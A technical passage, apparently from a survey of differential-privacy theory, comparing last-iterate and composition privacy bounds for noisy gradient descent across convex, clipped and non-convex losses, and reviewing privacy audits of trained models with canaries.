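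The analysis does not cover adaptive methods, which set the step size from earlier gradients. The differing record can influence the step sizes long after its own gradient was used, so the last k steps no longer apply the same maps to both runs. Altschuler and Talwar leave this case open.

### Losses with kinks

A bounded domain does not remove the need for smoothness. Bravo, Flores-Mella and Guzmán (2025), in *Mixing Times and Privacy Analysis for the Projected Langevin Algorithm*, extended the argument to maps that can push models apart in a controlled way. For convex losses with kinks, a gradient step can increase the squared distance between two models by up to (2ηL)². If both runs use the same data but start up to D apart, the best bound after k steps corresponds to

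μ² = ( D² / k + (2ηL)²·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) ) / (η²σ²).

Even for large k, this bound is more than 4L²/σ², which is 10,000 in the running example, and more data does not reduce it. Bravo and colleagues proved that their choice of amounts is optimal, so a better bound would require a different kind of argument.

They also studied losses between these two cases, whose gradients change by at most M‖v − w‖^p between models v and w, with p between 0 and 1. The privacy loss still levels off, at a somewhat higher value than for smooth losses. In their plots for n = 1000, the difference almost disappears once p reaches 0.7. The privacy loss also has a finite limit when the losses are smooth but not convex, but *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) finds that this limit grows with D² instead of D.

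A developer can also smooth the loss before training. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, replace each record's loss f with its *Moreau envelope*,

f_β(w) = min over v of [ f(v) + (β/2)‖w − v‖² ].

The envelope is convex and β-smooth, and it lies below f by at most L²/(2β). For η = 0.1, the step-size condition allows β = 20, so the loss changes by at most 0.025, regardless of the number of weights. Gaussian smoothing could change it by 0.5 with 100 weights. However, computing each gradient now requires solving a small optimisation problem.

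### The average of the models

The convergent bound covers the last model but not the average of all the models, which can reveal much more. In the linear example on the narrow domain, the last model reveals little about which of the two datasets was used, because a few steps of noise are enough to scatter it across the whole domain. But over a long run, the models trained on one dataset are near the left end of the domain slightly more often, and those trained on the other are near the right end slightly more often. Averaging preserves this small difference while the noise in the average shrinks like 1/√T, so the two averages become easier to tell apart as T grows.

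A rough calculation gives μ ≈ 0.09√T for the average, about nine tenths of the bound from composition. After 10,000 steps, the average has μ ≈ 9, while the last model has μ of at most 1.41. Therefore, no convergent bound can hold for the average in general, even on a bounded domain.

The 2019 algorithm of Bassily and colleagues publishes the average of its models. They prove its privacy with the moments accountant, which covers all the models and therefore their average, and they increase the noise variance in proportion to the number of steps. The algorithm can tolerate this much noise because it needs at most n/8 steps to reach the best possible accuracy, up to constant factors.

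Averaging only the last j models is much cheaper. The convergent bound covers the first of these models, and composition adds the cost of the j − 1 steps that follow:

μ² = 4Ds/(η²σ²) + (j − 1)·s²/(η²σ²).

On the narrow domain, publishing the last 50 models or their average raises the guaranteed μ only from 1.41 to 1.58.

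## Non-convex losses and clipped gradients

The guarantees that level off for convex losses also assume that the loss is smooth, that the length of each gradient has a known limit, and that the domain is bounded. Neural networks usually meet none of these conditions. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves a network's predictions unchanged, so the best models come in separate copies. A model halfway between two copies usually predicts badly, which means the loss is not convex. Many networks also contain rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero and put kinks in the loss. The gradients of neural networks have no fixed upper limit, so developers clip them. Standard training code also omits the projection that would keep the domain bounded.

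Composition still works, because it needs only the clipping. But does keeping the intermediate models secret still improve the guarantee?

Altschuler and Talwar considered losses with several separate minima the main obstacle. If a nonexpansive map φ fixes two models p and q, it must also fix every model x on the line segment between them, because φ(x) must be at least as close to both p and q as x is, and only x itself meets both conditions. The gradient map of a loss with two separate minima must therefore push some models apart, namely those on either side of the ridge between the minima.

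### When the gradient map stretches distances

In the shift argument for full batches, the remaining shift z_t and the amounts a_t that the noise removes follow the same recursion as for strongly convex losses:

z_t = c·z_{t−1} + s − a_t.

The shift starts and ends at zero and may never be negative. Adding up these equations over T steps gives

a₁ + … + a_T = sT + (c − 1)(z₁ + … + z_{T−1}).

If c ≥ 1, any part of the shift left for later does not shrink, so the amounts add up to at least sT and their squares to at least s²T. The shift argument therefore cannot improve on composition, which already gives μ² = s²T/(η²σ²).

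However, the last model can be far more private than this bound suggests. Suppose that all records share the concave loss −w²/2, and that one record has an extra term w in one dataset and −w in the other. In the running example, each step multiplies the model by c = 1.1, moves it by 0.0001 in a direction that depends on the dataset, and adds noise of 0.002. The model is Gaussian, and the calculation for the strongly convex quadratic also works for c > 1. As training continues, μ rises towards

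(s/(ησ)) · √( (c + 1)/(c − 1) ) = 0.46,

or ε = 1.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. After 100 steps the centres of the two distributions are 27.6 apart, but the noise has grown to a standard deviation of 60. Early noise grows as fast as the early effect of the record, and both soon drown out whatever later steps add. The last model therefore reveals no more than all the models from a run of 21 steps, whereas composition gives μ = 10 after 10,000 steps.

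To obtain 0.46 from the shift argument, we would have to remove about 1.9s in the first step, but the shift is only s at that point and cannot become negative. The argument cannot improve on composition because it assumes only that the map stretches distances by *at most* 1.1. Linear losses also satisfy this condition, and composition is exact for them.

The earlier double well with 999 cosine losses is a less artificial case. Without noise, the last record determined which valley the model fell into. With noise of 0.002 per step, the ridge acts like the concave quadratic, and the model falls into the valley favored by the record only about 59% of the time. The model's position within the valley also reveals a little about the record. A rough calculation gives a total privacy loss of about μ = 0.6, however long training lasts.

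### What clipping does to a convex loss

Clipping each record's gradient to length C limits the step gap for full batches to 2ηC/n for any loss. But it can also make the gradient map of a convex loss expansive.

Suppose the models have two weights, C = 1, η = 0.1, and every record has the loss (w₁² + 0.1w₂²)/2. At the models (0.8, 6) and (0.9, 6.2), the gradients are (0.8, 0.6), which has length exactly 1, and (0.9, 0.62), which clipping shortens to about (0.82, 0.57). The second model has the larger second weight, but its clipped gradient reduces that weight by less. One step therefore increases the distance between the models by 0.85%. Without clipping, the distance would shrink by 2.7%.

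Chien and Li asked whether the clipped map is still nonexpansive when the loss is convex and smooth. This example shows that it may not be, even if the loss is strongly convex.

Generalised linear models, such as two-class logistic regression, are an exception because their clipped gradients are still the gradients of a convex loss. The original loss is f(⟨w, x⟩), where f is convex and x is a record's feature vector. Its gradient, f′(⟨w, x⟩)·x, always lies along x, so clipping only limits the slope f′ to between −C/‖x‖ and C/‖x‖. The clipped slope still never decreases, so it is the slope of a convex function that equals f where |f′| ≤ C/‖x‖ and is linear on either side. *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (Song, Steinke and colleagues, 2021) proved this. For the squared loss, the new function is the Huber loss.

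The clipped loss curves no more than the original, so the convergent bounds for smooth convex losses apply with C in place of L. The bounds for strongly convex losses also apply if the developer adds the gradient of the penalty after clipping. If the penalty were clipped together with the loss, the gradient would no longer be parallel to x, and the argument would fail.

However, the clipped loss may have its minimum at a different point. Song and colleagues construct a logistic regression problem with gradients of length up to 1, in which clipping the gradients to a length below 1/4 causes an error that does not vanish as the dataset grows.

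With three or more classes, the clipped gradients of the usual logistic loss are not the gradients of any single function, apart from functions with very irregular kinks, as Song and colleagues also proved. Clipping the part of the gradient for each class separately does not help. As in the example with two weights, the gradient changes direction as well as length when the model moves, and clipping keeps the change in direction but discards the change in length.

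### How expansive a clipped step can be

Clipping is a projection onto a ball, so it never increases the distance between two gradients. If the loss is M-smooth, the clipped gradients at two models differ by at most M times the distance between the models. As Chien and Li note, the clipped gradient map therefore has c ≤ 1 + ηM, whether or not the loss is convex. In the running example, this bound is 1.1.

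Kong and Ribero (2024), in *Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-traversed DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses*, derived constants that depend on how far the loss is from convex. Suppose that the loss curves downwards by at most m₋ and upwards by at most M. Without clipping, and for step sizes up to 1/(M + m₋), their constant is

√( 1 + 2ηm₋·(1 + m₋/(2(M + m₋))) ),

which falls to 1 as the loss becomes convex. For losses with second derivatives, the eigenvalue calculation from the noiseless analysis gives 1 + ηm₋ for the same step sizes, which is never larger. With clipping, and for step sizes up to half as large, Kong and Ribero multiply their constant by √2.

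For convex losses the clipped constant is √2 ≈ 1.41, however small the step. This is only an upper bound, and for small steps 1 + ηM is already better. Second derivatives allow a further improvement. Let A be the matrix of second derivatives, û the direction of the gradient and x a direction of length 1 in which two nearby models differ. When clipping is active, it removes the part of Ax that lies along û and may shrink the rest. With q = xᵀAx, the length of Ax is at most √(Mq), and the product of the components of x and Ax along û is at most (‖Ax‖ + q)/2. After the step, the squared distance between the models has therefore grown at most by the factor

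1 + η(√(Mq) − q) + η²Mq.

The worst q gives c² ≤ 1 + ηM/(4(1 − ηM)) for ηM up to 1/2. In the running example, c is at most 1.014.

### Records that rest between uses

When updates expand distances and every step uses the differing record, the shift argument gives no gain. With cyclic batches, noise from the other steps can still hide part of the record's effect. For a record used once, the formula for strongly convex losses still holds, but for c > 1 the sum under its square root, 1 + c⁻² + c⁻⁴ + …, approaches c²/(c² − 1) instead of growing without limit. With c = 1.1, the sum never exceeds 5.8, so later noise reduces μ by at most a factor of 2.4. In the one-pass example with 1,000 records and σ = 2, the first record has μ = 0.42, compared with 0.03 for convex losses.

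Over E passes, the noise between two uses of a record can hide the effect of the earlier use. With l batches per pass, write

θ = 1/(1 + c⁻² + … + c^(−2(l−1))).

The worst record then has μ² = (s/(ησ))²·(1 + (E − 1)θ). The proof by shifted interpolation works for any c, so it gives this as a Gaussian guarantee. The table shows the result for the same example after 100 passes.

| Loss | c | μ for the last record |
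|---|---|---|
| Convex, no clipping | 1 | 1.05 |
| Convex, clipped | 1.014 | 1.9 |
| Non-convex, clipped or not | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Any loss, by composition | – | 10 |

For c > 1 the bound still grows like √E, but more slowly than composition.

Kong and Ribero proved a Rényi bound of this form:

(4αC²/(b²σ²))·(1 + Eθ).

They also allow each step to end with a proximal map, which generalises projection and can handle penalties with kinks, such as the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Without clipping, their theorem gives a privacy bound of 21α for the non-convex loss in the table, compared with 50α from composition.

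With clipping, their constant c is at least √2, so θ is at least 1/2 and their bound is at least 2αC²(E + 2)/(b²σ²). Composition gives 2αC²E/(b²σ²), with E + 1 in place of E if training stops partway through a pass. Their theorem for clipped gradients on an unbounded domain therefore never improves on composition. In the example, its bound is at least 51α after 100 passes. The smaller constants for clipped maps avoid this problem.

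### Bounded domains without convexity

Chien and Li proved that the privacy loss levels off for smooth non-convex losses if a projection keeps all models in a convex set of diameter D. They split the noise in each of the last k steps into two parts, as Altschuler and Talwar did in their proof for random batches. One part hides the difference between the two datasets' gradients, and the other hides the distance between the two models at the start of those k steps.

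To bound this distance, they track it forward from the start of training with their tightened recursion for noiseless runs, capped at D. With d₀ = 0, it follows

d_t = min( c·d_{t−1} + s, d_{t−1} + 2ηL, D ).

Early in training, d_t can be much smaller than D.

The noise then has to remove the distance d = d_{T−k} over the last k steps. Both runs now apply the same maps, so the distance grows by a factor of c per step but gains nothing new. The amounts removed must satisfy

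c⁻¹a₁ + c⁻²a₂ + … + c^(−k)a_k = d.

If a share β_j of the noise variance in step j hides the different gradients, removing a distance a_j in that step adds a privacy loss proportional to a_j²/(1 − β_j). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total loss is smallest when a_j is proportional to (1 − β_j)c^(−j). For c > 1, this choice removes most of the distance early, before the maps stretch it. This is possible because the distance already exists when the last k steps begin.

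For full batches, the theorem gives the Rényi bound

(α/(2η²σ²)) · [ Σ s²/β_j + d²/Σ (1 − β_j)c^(−2j) ],

where both sums run from j = 1 to k. (In the theorem itself, d is the smallest of s(1 + c + … + c^(T−k−1)), 2ηL(T − k) and D.) The developer can choose k and the shares β_j to make the bound as small as possible. For non-convex losses c = 1 + ηM, with or without clipping. The same formula covers convex losses with c = 1 and strongly convex losses with c = 1 − ηm, provided that clipping never takes effect.

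In a long run with c > 1, the distance before the last k steps reaches D. The sum in the second denominator is at most 1/(c² − 1), even if all the noise goes towards hiding the distance. This term alone therefore contributes at least

D²(c² − 1)/(η²σ²)

to μ². With the best choice of k and β_j, the whole bound comes to

μ² = (c + 1)·D·( (c − 1)D + 2s )/(η²σ²),

apart from rounding k to a whole number. The best k is the number of steps in which the gap between two noiseless runs could grow from zero to D. For c = 1 the formula becomes 4Ds/(η²σ²), the limit for convex losses.

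| Value of μ² for long runs | D = 1 | D = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, c = 1 | 200 | 2 |
| Non-convex, c = 1.1, distance term alone | 52,500 | 5.25 |
| Non-convex, c = 1.1, whole bound | 52,710 | 7.35 |
| Last step's noise alone | 250,000 | 25 |

The last row is D²/(η²σ²), the value for output perturbation on the same domain, and omits the slight stretching by the last gradient map. For D = 0.01, the non-convex bound is μ = 2.7, or ε of about 14.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. It improves on composition after 735 steps, compared with 200 for convex losses. For D = 1, the bound improves on composition only after more than five million steps, when the guarantee is already useless.

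Adding records barely lowers the non-convex limit, because its term (c² − 1)D² doesn't depend on the number of records, n. With a million records and D = 1, μ² is still about 52,500, compared with 0.2 for convex losses, where the limit falls as 1/n. The proof allows for one record having already sent the two runs to opposite ends of the domain, so the noise has to hide a difference as large as the domain's width.

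Kong and Ribero's theorem for bounded domains is weaker still. With their constant for c, its Rényi bound corresponds to

μ = (cD + 2ηC/b)/(ησ),

which relies entirely on the noise of the last step. For full batches and D = 0.01, this gives μ = 5.7.

### Gradients that are continuous but not smooth

Chien and Li also cover the case between smooth losses and losses with kinks, where gradients change by at most H‖v − w‖^p between models v and w. Such gradients are called Hölder continuous. For p < 1, the gradient map may have no finite c, because it can stretch very small distances by an enormous factor. Instead, a step turns a distance z into at most

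g(z) = z + ηH·z^p.

With p = 1/2 and ηH = 0.1, a distance of 0.0001 can grow elevenfold to 0.0011, while a distance of 1 grows by only 10%.

To track the distance forward, the proof applies the function g instead of multiplying by c. Allowing a shift of g⁻¹(z) before the map is enough to allow a shift of z after it. The rest of the argument is the same, but the best shift amounts generally have no closed formula, so the developer has to find them numerically. For random batches, the privacy loss of a sampled Gaussian step replaces the term for the different gradients.

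Even for a smooth loss, p < 1 can give a better bound if H is much smaller than M. Chien and Li illustrate this with a small neural network whose constants they estimated from experiments. These estimates don't guarantee privacy, because H must hold for every pair of models in the domain and every possible record. Chien and Li also expect the constants to be large when the proof treats all of a network's weights as a single vector. They suggest analysing the layers separately, as other researchers have done for networks whose design limits the gradients without clipping.

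### Contraction by the noise itself

So far, contraction has meant that the gradient map brings two models closer together. Even if the gradient map is expansive, noise can also shrink the divergence between two distributions, because two different starting points can lead to the same noisy result.

Asoodeh, Diaz and Calmon measured this effect with the hockey-stick divergence H_γ, which gives δ directly when γ = e^ε. The *contraction coefficient* of a noisy step K is the largest factor by which H_γ can change when both distributions go through K. They proved that it equals

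sup H_γ( K(v)‖K(w) ) over all starting models v and w,

so the worst case is a pair of fixed starting points.

The coefficient cannot be larger than the supremum. Suppose that H_γ(P‖Q) = δ. The positive part of P − γQ then has mass δ, and the negative part has mass δ + γ − 1, which is at least γδ. Let p and q be these two parts, each rescaled to total mass 1. After the step, K(P) − γK(Q) is at most δ·(K(p) − γK(q)), so H_γ(K(P)‖K(Q)) is at most δ·H_γ(K(p)‖K(q)). Averaging over starting points drawn from p and q shows that H_γ(K(p)‖K(q)) is no larger than the supremum.

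For Gaussian noise, the supremum is the exact δ of a Gaussian mechanism with μ = R/(ησ), where R is the largest distance between two models after the gradient map. On an unbounded domain, R is usually infinite, so the coefficient is 1 and the theorem gives no gain. On a domain of diameter D, clipping gradients to norm C guarantees R ≤ D + 2ηC for any loss, convex or not. If the loss is smooth, R is also at most cD.

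In the one-pass example with σ = 2, D = 1 and c = 1.1, R is at most 1.1 and the noise on the model is 0.2. At ε = 1, the contraction coefficient is 0.990. The first record's own step has δ = 0.127, and the 999 later steps reduce this to about 8 × 10⁻⁶. The shift argument gives δ = 0.0018 at the same ε, because its bound soon stops improving when c = 1.1. The contraction coefficient gives the better bound for records with more than about 435 later steps.

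Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, extended this method to random batches over many steps. Let p = b/n be the probability that a batch contains the differing record, and let θ now be the contraction coefficient with R = D + 2ηC. If the batch does not contain the record, both runs apply the same map and the noise multiplies the divergence by at most θ. If it does, they assume the worst about the past, a divergence of 1, and the noise reduces it to θ. This gives

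δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − p)θ·δ_t + pθ.

The bound approaches pθ/(1 − (1 − p)θ) exponentially fast. It requires only clipping and projection, without convexity or smoothness.

One of the paper's examples has D = 3, C = 2, η = 0.01 and p = 0.001, and each step adds noise of 1 to every weight. At ε = 3, the limit of δ is about 0.0014, which is larger than p. For δ = 10⁻⁵, ε has to be about 11. The noise is large for a domain only 3 across, so even this modest guarantee requires a very noisy model.

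The gain comes from the steps that skip the record. With full batches, p = 1, so the limit is θ, the value for the last step's noise alone. Chien and Li call this the main weakness of the method. But the method gives δ directly, without a conversion from Rényi bounds, and has no conditions on α or σ.

Asoodeh and Diaz also tried to replace the projection with a penalty that shrinks the weights at every step. The weights then stay in a ball only with high probability. The chance of leaving a fixed ball at some point grows with the number of steps, and a larger ball weakens the contraction. They could not establish whether the resulting bound levels off.

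### Do non-convex counterexamples contradict these bounds?

Altschuler and Talwar wrote that simple non-convex counterexamples make the privacy loss diverge, so any extension would need further assumptions about the loss. This seems to conflict with the later theorems, but they add a condition that limits any divergence. On a domain of diameter D, two clipped updates are never more than D + 2ηC apart. The last step's noise therefore guarantees

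μ ≤ (D + 2ηC)/(ησ)

after any number of steps and for any loss. The privacy loss can grow without limit only if the domain is unbounded, or if D becomes ever larger relative to the noise.

Below this ceiling, a non-convex loss can still preserve information that the noise would erase under a convex loss. If a record's influence has moved the model into one of two deep valleys, later steps keep it there, and the noise may take extremely long to move it to the other. Some researchers have constructed losses that use such effects to leak everything through the last model. Chien and Li argue that one such construction does not contradict their theorem, which requires gradients to change continuously. A bounded domain would keep μ finite even for a loss whose gradients jump, but the ceiling may be far too high to guarantee meaningful privacy.

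## What attacks on the final model show

For neural networks, the proofs don't show how much less the last model reveals than the composition bound allows. In *privacy auditing*, an auditor attacks the training algorithm and turns the attack's success rate into a lower bound on ε. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), audits can also estimate the leakage to realistic attackers, who may not see the intermediate models.

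### How an audit works

The auditor picks a dataset and one extra record, called a *canary*, then trains many models with the canary and many without it, using fresh noise each time. Neighbouring datasets in this section differ by one added record, and a single use of the record has μ = 1/ν, where ν is the noise multiplier. The auditor gives each model a score, such as minus its loss on the canary, and guesses that training included the canary if the score is above a threshold.

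The wrong guesses give estimates of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. Because the number of models is limited, the auditor replaces these estimates with upper confidence limits p̄ and r̄. No test of a μ-Gaussian private algorithm can beat the curve G_μ, so with the chosen confidence, usually 95%,

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − p̄) − Φ⁻¹(r̄).

The auditor then converts μ to ε. They can also use the definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy directly, which gives ε ≥ ln((1 − p̄ − δ)/r̄).

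The two routes can give very different results. Suppose an attack makes no mistakes on 500 models of each kind, so that both error rates are below 0.74% with high confidence. The direct formula gives ε ≥ 4.9, while the Gaussian route gives 32 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The larger figure assumes that the whole error curve has the Gaussian shape, and it can be too high if the curve doesn't. For example, randomised response with 73% truthful answers has a true ε of 1, but its error rates of 27% correspond to μ = 1.23, which converts to ε = 5.6.

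*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the Gaussian route as a heuristic. The heuristic is more plausible after many noisy steps, when a central limit theorem applies.

Many auditors also try every threshold on the same scores and report the largest lower bound, which can make the bound too high. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 such audits of an algorithm with a known μ. In the worst setting, the supposed 95% lower bound exceeded the true μ in 19.4% of audits, instead of at most 5%. Auditors can avoid this by choosing the threshold on a separate part of the scores or by using confidence limits that hold for all thresholds at once. When Dorseuil and colleagues applied valid methods to five earlier audits, the lower bounds fell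 by 5% to 93%, partly because the valid methods are conservative.

### What a gap means

If an attack gives a valid lower bound on ε that exceeds the proved value, there is probably an error in the proof or the code, as in Wang and colleagues' audits of DP-SGD software. If the two match, nobody can prove a smaller ε without changing the assumptions. If the lower bound is far below the proved ε, the proof may be loose, the attack may be weak, or the auditor may have trained too few models. An audit also tests one canary in one dataset, while the guarantee covers every record in every dataset.

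In August 2026, Modi and colleagues showed how far apart the two numbers can be. They trained small convolutional networks with a proved ε of 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵, 200 with each canary and 200 without. They then repeated the audits with a filter that, after each pass, removes as suspicious the five records in each class whose gradients have the largest single entries. The table shows the audited ε.

| Canary | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, filtered | MNIST | MNIST, filtered |
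|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to fool the model | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
| Image with a wrong label | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Image along the direction in which the data vary least | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

Filtering lowered test accuracy by less than one percentage point and left the proved ε at 10. Each record's score depends only on that record and the current model, so two datasets that differ in one record still differ in at most one after the highest-scoring records are removed from each. The audited ε fell because the filter caught the canaries, so the drop is little evidence about records the filter doesn't find unusual. Modi and colleagues present the audited ε as a measure of privacy against current attacks, not as a guarantee.

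### Stronger attacks on the final model

Some of the gap between the proved and audited ε in earlier audits came from weak attacks. The privacy proof for DP-SGD holds for any initial weights, so Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, chose initial weights that make the canary easier to detect. At a proved ε of 10, their audits gave 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10. With only 1,000 training records, these rose to 7.21 and 6.95.

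Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, gave the attacker more control by letting it directly choose the gradients a canary would contribute, without having to find the canary. The attacker must fix these gradients before training and sees only the initial and final weights, but knows which records are in each batch.

The attack puts the full permitted gradient length C into one randomly chosen weight and measures how far that weight has moved by the end of training. On CIFAR-10, Cebere and colleagues tested a convolutional network with 62,006 weights and a ResNet with 11 million, using batches of 128. The gradients of the other records are spread over all 62,006 weights in the convolutional network, so they add only about 0.002C to a typical weight and barely disturb the signal. A network for housing data had only 68 weights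 and used batches of 400, so the same estimate is 5.9C. For this network, a stronger version of the attack first simulates training and picks the weight that moves least.

When every step used the crafted gradient, the audits matched the composition bound for the large networks and nearly matched it for the small one, as the earlier calculation for linear losses predicts. Cebere and colleagues conclude from this result that hiding the intermediate models does not help a record that takes part in every step. That is true for a guarantee that must cover arbitrary gradients, but not for every loss, as the strongly convex running example showed.

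They also ran longer training in which only every fifth or every 25th step used the crafted gradient. The number of uses stayed at 250, so composition gave the same bound, but the attack became weaker. In the linear case, this happens because the noise from all steps, including those without the crafted gradient, helps hide the 250 uses. With ν = 4, μ falls from 3.95 when every step uses the crafted gradient to 1.77 when every fifth step does and 0.79 when every 25th does. The corresponding ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ falls from 24 to 8.6 and 3.3.

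Both of these 2024 papers chose the threshold on the same scores. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated one experiment from each. In one, they fine-tuned the last layer of a CIFAR-10 model from adversarial initial weights, and in the other, they attacked a randomly chosen weight of the housing network at every step. The table shows averages over 16 repetitions, with the best of the valid methods in the last column.

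| Audit | Proved ε | Original method | Valid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| | 4 | 3.47 | 2.74 |
| | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |
| Cebere and colleagues | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| | 8 | 7.11 | 6.60 |
| | 24 | 20.02 | 18.94 |

The correction matters most at small ε. At larger values, the final model still reveals most of what composition allows in these experiments.

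Audits of this kind take a lot of compute; the CIFAR-10 experiments of Cebere and colleagues took about 3,500 GPU hours. A one-run audit needs less because only a single model is trained. Each of many canaries is included or left out at random, and the audit score is the number the attacker guesses correctly. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) uses this design for attackers who see only the final model, and also optimises the canaries. According to Dorseuil and colleagues, one-run audits do not yet come close to the proved bounds in this setting.

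### An estimate based on linear losses

Since constant gradients make the strongest known attacks, linear losses might serve to predict how much a real model leaks. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, turned this idea into a formula. Suppose that each record joins each of T batches independently with probability q. If all losses are linear, then, in units of the clipping length, the attacker has to distinguish

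N(0, ν²T) from Binomial(T, q) + N(0, ν²T).

The binomial variable counts how often training used the canary. An attacker who sees every model can look for the few steps that stand out, but in the last model the noise from all the steps obscures them. With q = 0.01, T = 1,024 and ν = 0.5, hiding the earlier models lowers μ from roughly 2.3 under composition to 0.64. If q = 1, hiding them does not lower μ.

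Steinke and colleagues compared this estimate with audits of a WideResNet image classifier, training 512 models with the canary and 512 without it. They also fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 on PersonaChat, a dataset of conversations, using canaries made of tokens absent from the data.

| Training | Batch size | ε from composition | ε from linear estimate | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
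| | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2, PersonaChat | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Smaller batches greatly increase the ε from composition but hardly change the estimate, the audit or the quality of the model. Steinke and colleagues conclude that private training may not need the large batches commonly used now. A developer who has to state a guarantee still needs the ε from composition, because the estimate is not a proof.

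The audits also give values far below the estimate, except in one test where they came close. That test used 100,000 runs with a constant canary gradient and no gradients from other records. This setup reproduces the linear case almost exactly, so the result confirms the formula but not its use for neural networks.

The estimate is also too low for some losses. One combines a linear loss with a quadratic penalty that halves the model at every step. With three steps, q = 0.1 and ν = 1, its ε is at least 2.274 at δ = 10⁻⁶, compared with 2.222 for the linear loss alone. The difference is small because the penalty shrinks old noise and old signal together, and the two effects nearly cancel. Across many other settings, the excess was at most 3%. The estimate is much too low only when the model records its own history.

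### Losses that remember

Cebere and colleagues built a simple loss for which later steps can preserve the effect of the first. Training uses the crafted gradient only in the first step, after which the model is on one side or the other of a ridge in the loss. Over the next 24 steps, the other records' gradients push it further to that side. With batches of 16, the audit after 25 steps matched the bound for the first step. With small batches and large noise, the audited ε fell but levelled off above zero, whereas for convex losses it would keep falling.

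The ridge contributes less to the match for large batches than it seems to. In the equations, the batch size divides the noise in later steps but not in the first. With batches of 16, the 24 later steps together add only 0.31 times as much noise as the first, so μ would stay at 96% of its original value even with a flat loss.

In much longer runs, the ridge does matter. If the push is strong compared with the noise, the model stays on its side of the ridge, and a balanced test remains as accurate as it was after the first step, so no smaller μ can hold. But eventually the side is the only information left, which makes the result a form of randomised response. For ν = 1, the balanced error rate is 31%, so ε is 0.81, compared with 4.38 for the first step alone at δ = 10⁻⁵. Hiding the intermediate models would therefore still improve the (ε, δ) guarantee, but an audit that uses the Gaussian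 conversion would not detect the improvement.

Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, removed even that gain with a loss that stores the evidence from every step. The model has a single weight, and its decimal digits hold two kinds of information. The higher digits hold a running total of the evidence for the canary, and the lower digits hold the newest noisy gradient. At each step, the gradient function does the following:

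1. It splits the weight into the running total and the newest value v.
2. It computes the evidence in v, which is ln(q·p₁(v)/p₀(v) + 1 − q), where p₁ and p₀ are the densities of the noisy gradient with and without the canary.
3. It adds this number to the total and erases v.

Clipping prevents any one record from making such a large change, so the loss spreads the change across all the records in the batch. The step then adds the next noisy gradient in the lower digits. At the end, the total is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the whole run, apart from rounding. This is the best possible test statistic for an attacker who sees every model, and here anyone can recover it from the last model alone.

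Annamalai tested this on a dataset of ten billion zeros, with and without a single 1. Each audit used 10,000 runs, with either 100 steps and q = 0.1 or 1,024 steps and q = 0.01. For proved ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 10, the audited values matched the proved ones, except that some were slightly higher because the audit used no confidence limits. The conclusion does not depend on these audits, since it follows from the construction.

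Steinke and colleagues reached the same result in a different way. In one example, each step moves every weight's value to the next weight and multiplies it by a large constant, so the final model contains a copy of each earlier noisy gradient with almost no further noise added. No smooth penalty has a gradient that does this, because the gradient's matrix of derivatives would not be symmetric. They also built a version without a penalty, using a nonlinear model and maliciously chosen training data, and the audit of its last model again matched composition.

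### A worst-case loss against ordinary losses

A theorem that assumes only clipped gradients must hold for every loss, including Annamalai's, for which any bound below composition's is false. No such theorem can therefore improve on composition, even though nobody would train a useful model with that loss. Linear losses had already shown this for the case where every step uses the record. Annamalai's example extends the result to random batches, where hiding the intermediate models does improve privacy for linear losses.

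An additional assumption can exclude Annamalai's example, in which the gradient jumps wherever the rounding changes and the weight needs a wide range to store its digits. Chien and Li's non-convex theorem assumes limits on how quickly the gradient changes and on the weight's range. *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* assumes both limits too, and also changes how training adds noise. Assuming only that the gradient is continuous would not prevent the weight from storing information. Cebere and colleagues note that rescaling can remove the jump in their ridge, so a useful theorem has to depend on how quickly the gradient may change.

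It is still unknown whether ordinary neural networks have some property that protects earlier records, and Annamalai leaves the question open for standard choices such as rectified linear units with cross-entropy loss. Audits give values of about 2, compared with a proved value of 8. Such a property could explain the difference, but so could attacks that are still too weak, and adversarial initial weights have already narrowed the gap.

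The main uncertainty is how a real record can affect training. Cebere and colleagues cite Feng and Tramèr, who designed networks in which one well-chosen record produces almost the same single-weight gradient throughout training. If training uses that record only occasionally, the record would also have to control the gradients of all the other records for the privacy loss to match the composition bound. Cebere and colleagues consider this unlikely.

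## Which accounting gives the stronger guarantee, case by case

A developer who publishes only the final model can account for its privacy with composition or with a last-iterate bound. Both limit how well an attacker who sees the final model can tell neighbouring datasets apart, so if both bounds are valid, the developer can report the smaller ε. Calculating both, even after training, reveals nothing more about the data because the calculations use only public settings such as the step size and the number of steps.

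The table compares the two accountings for the running example. In every row, gradients have length at most 1, either by assumption or through clipping, which is all that composition requires. The single-pass rows use one record per step and σ = 2, and all other rows use full batches and σ = 0.02.

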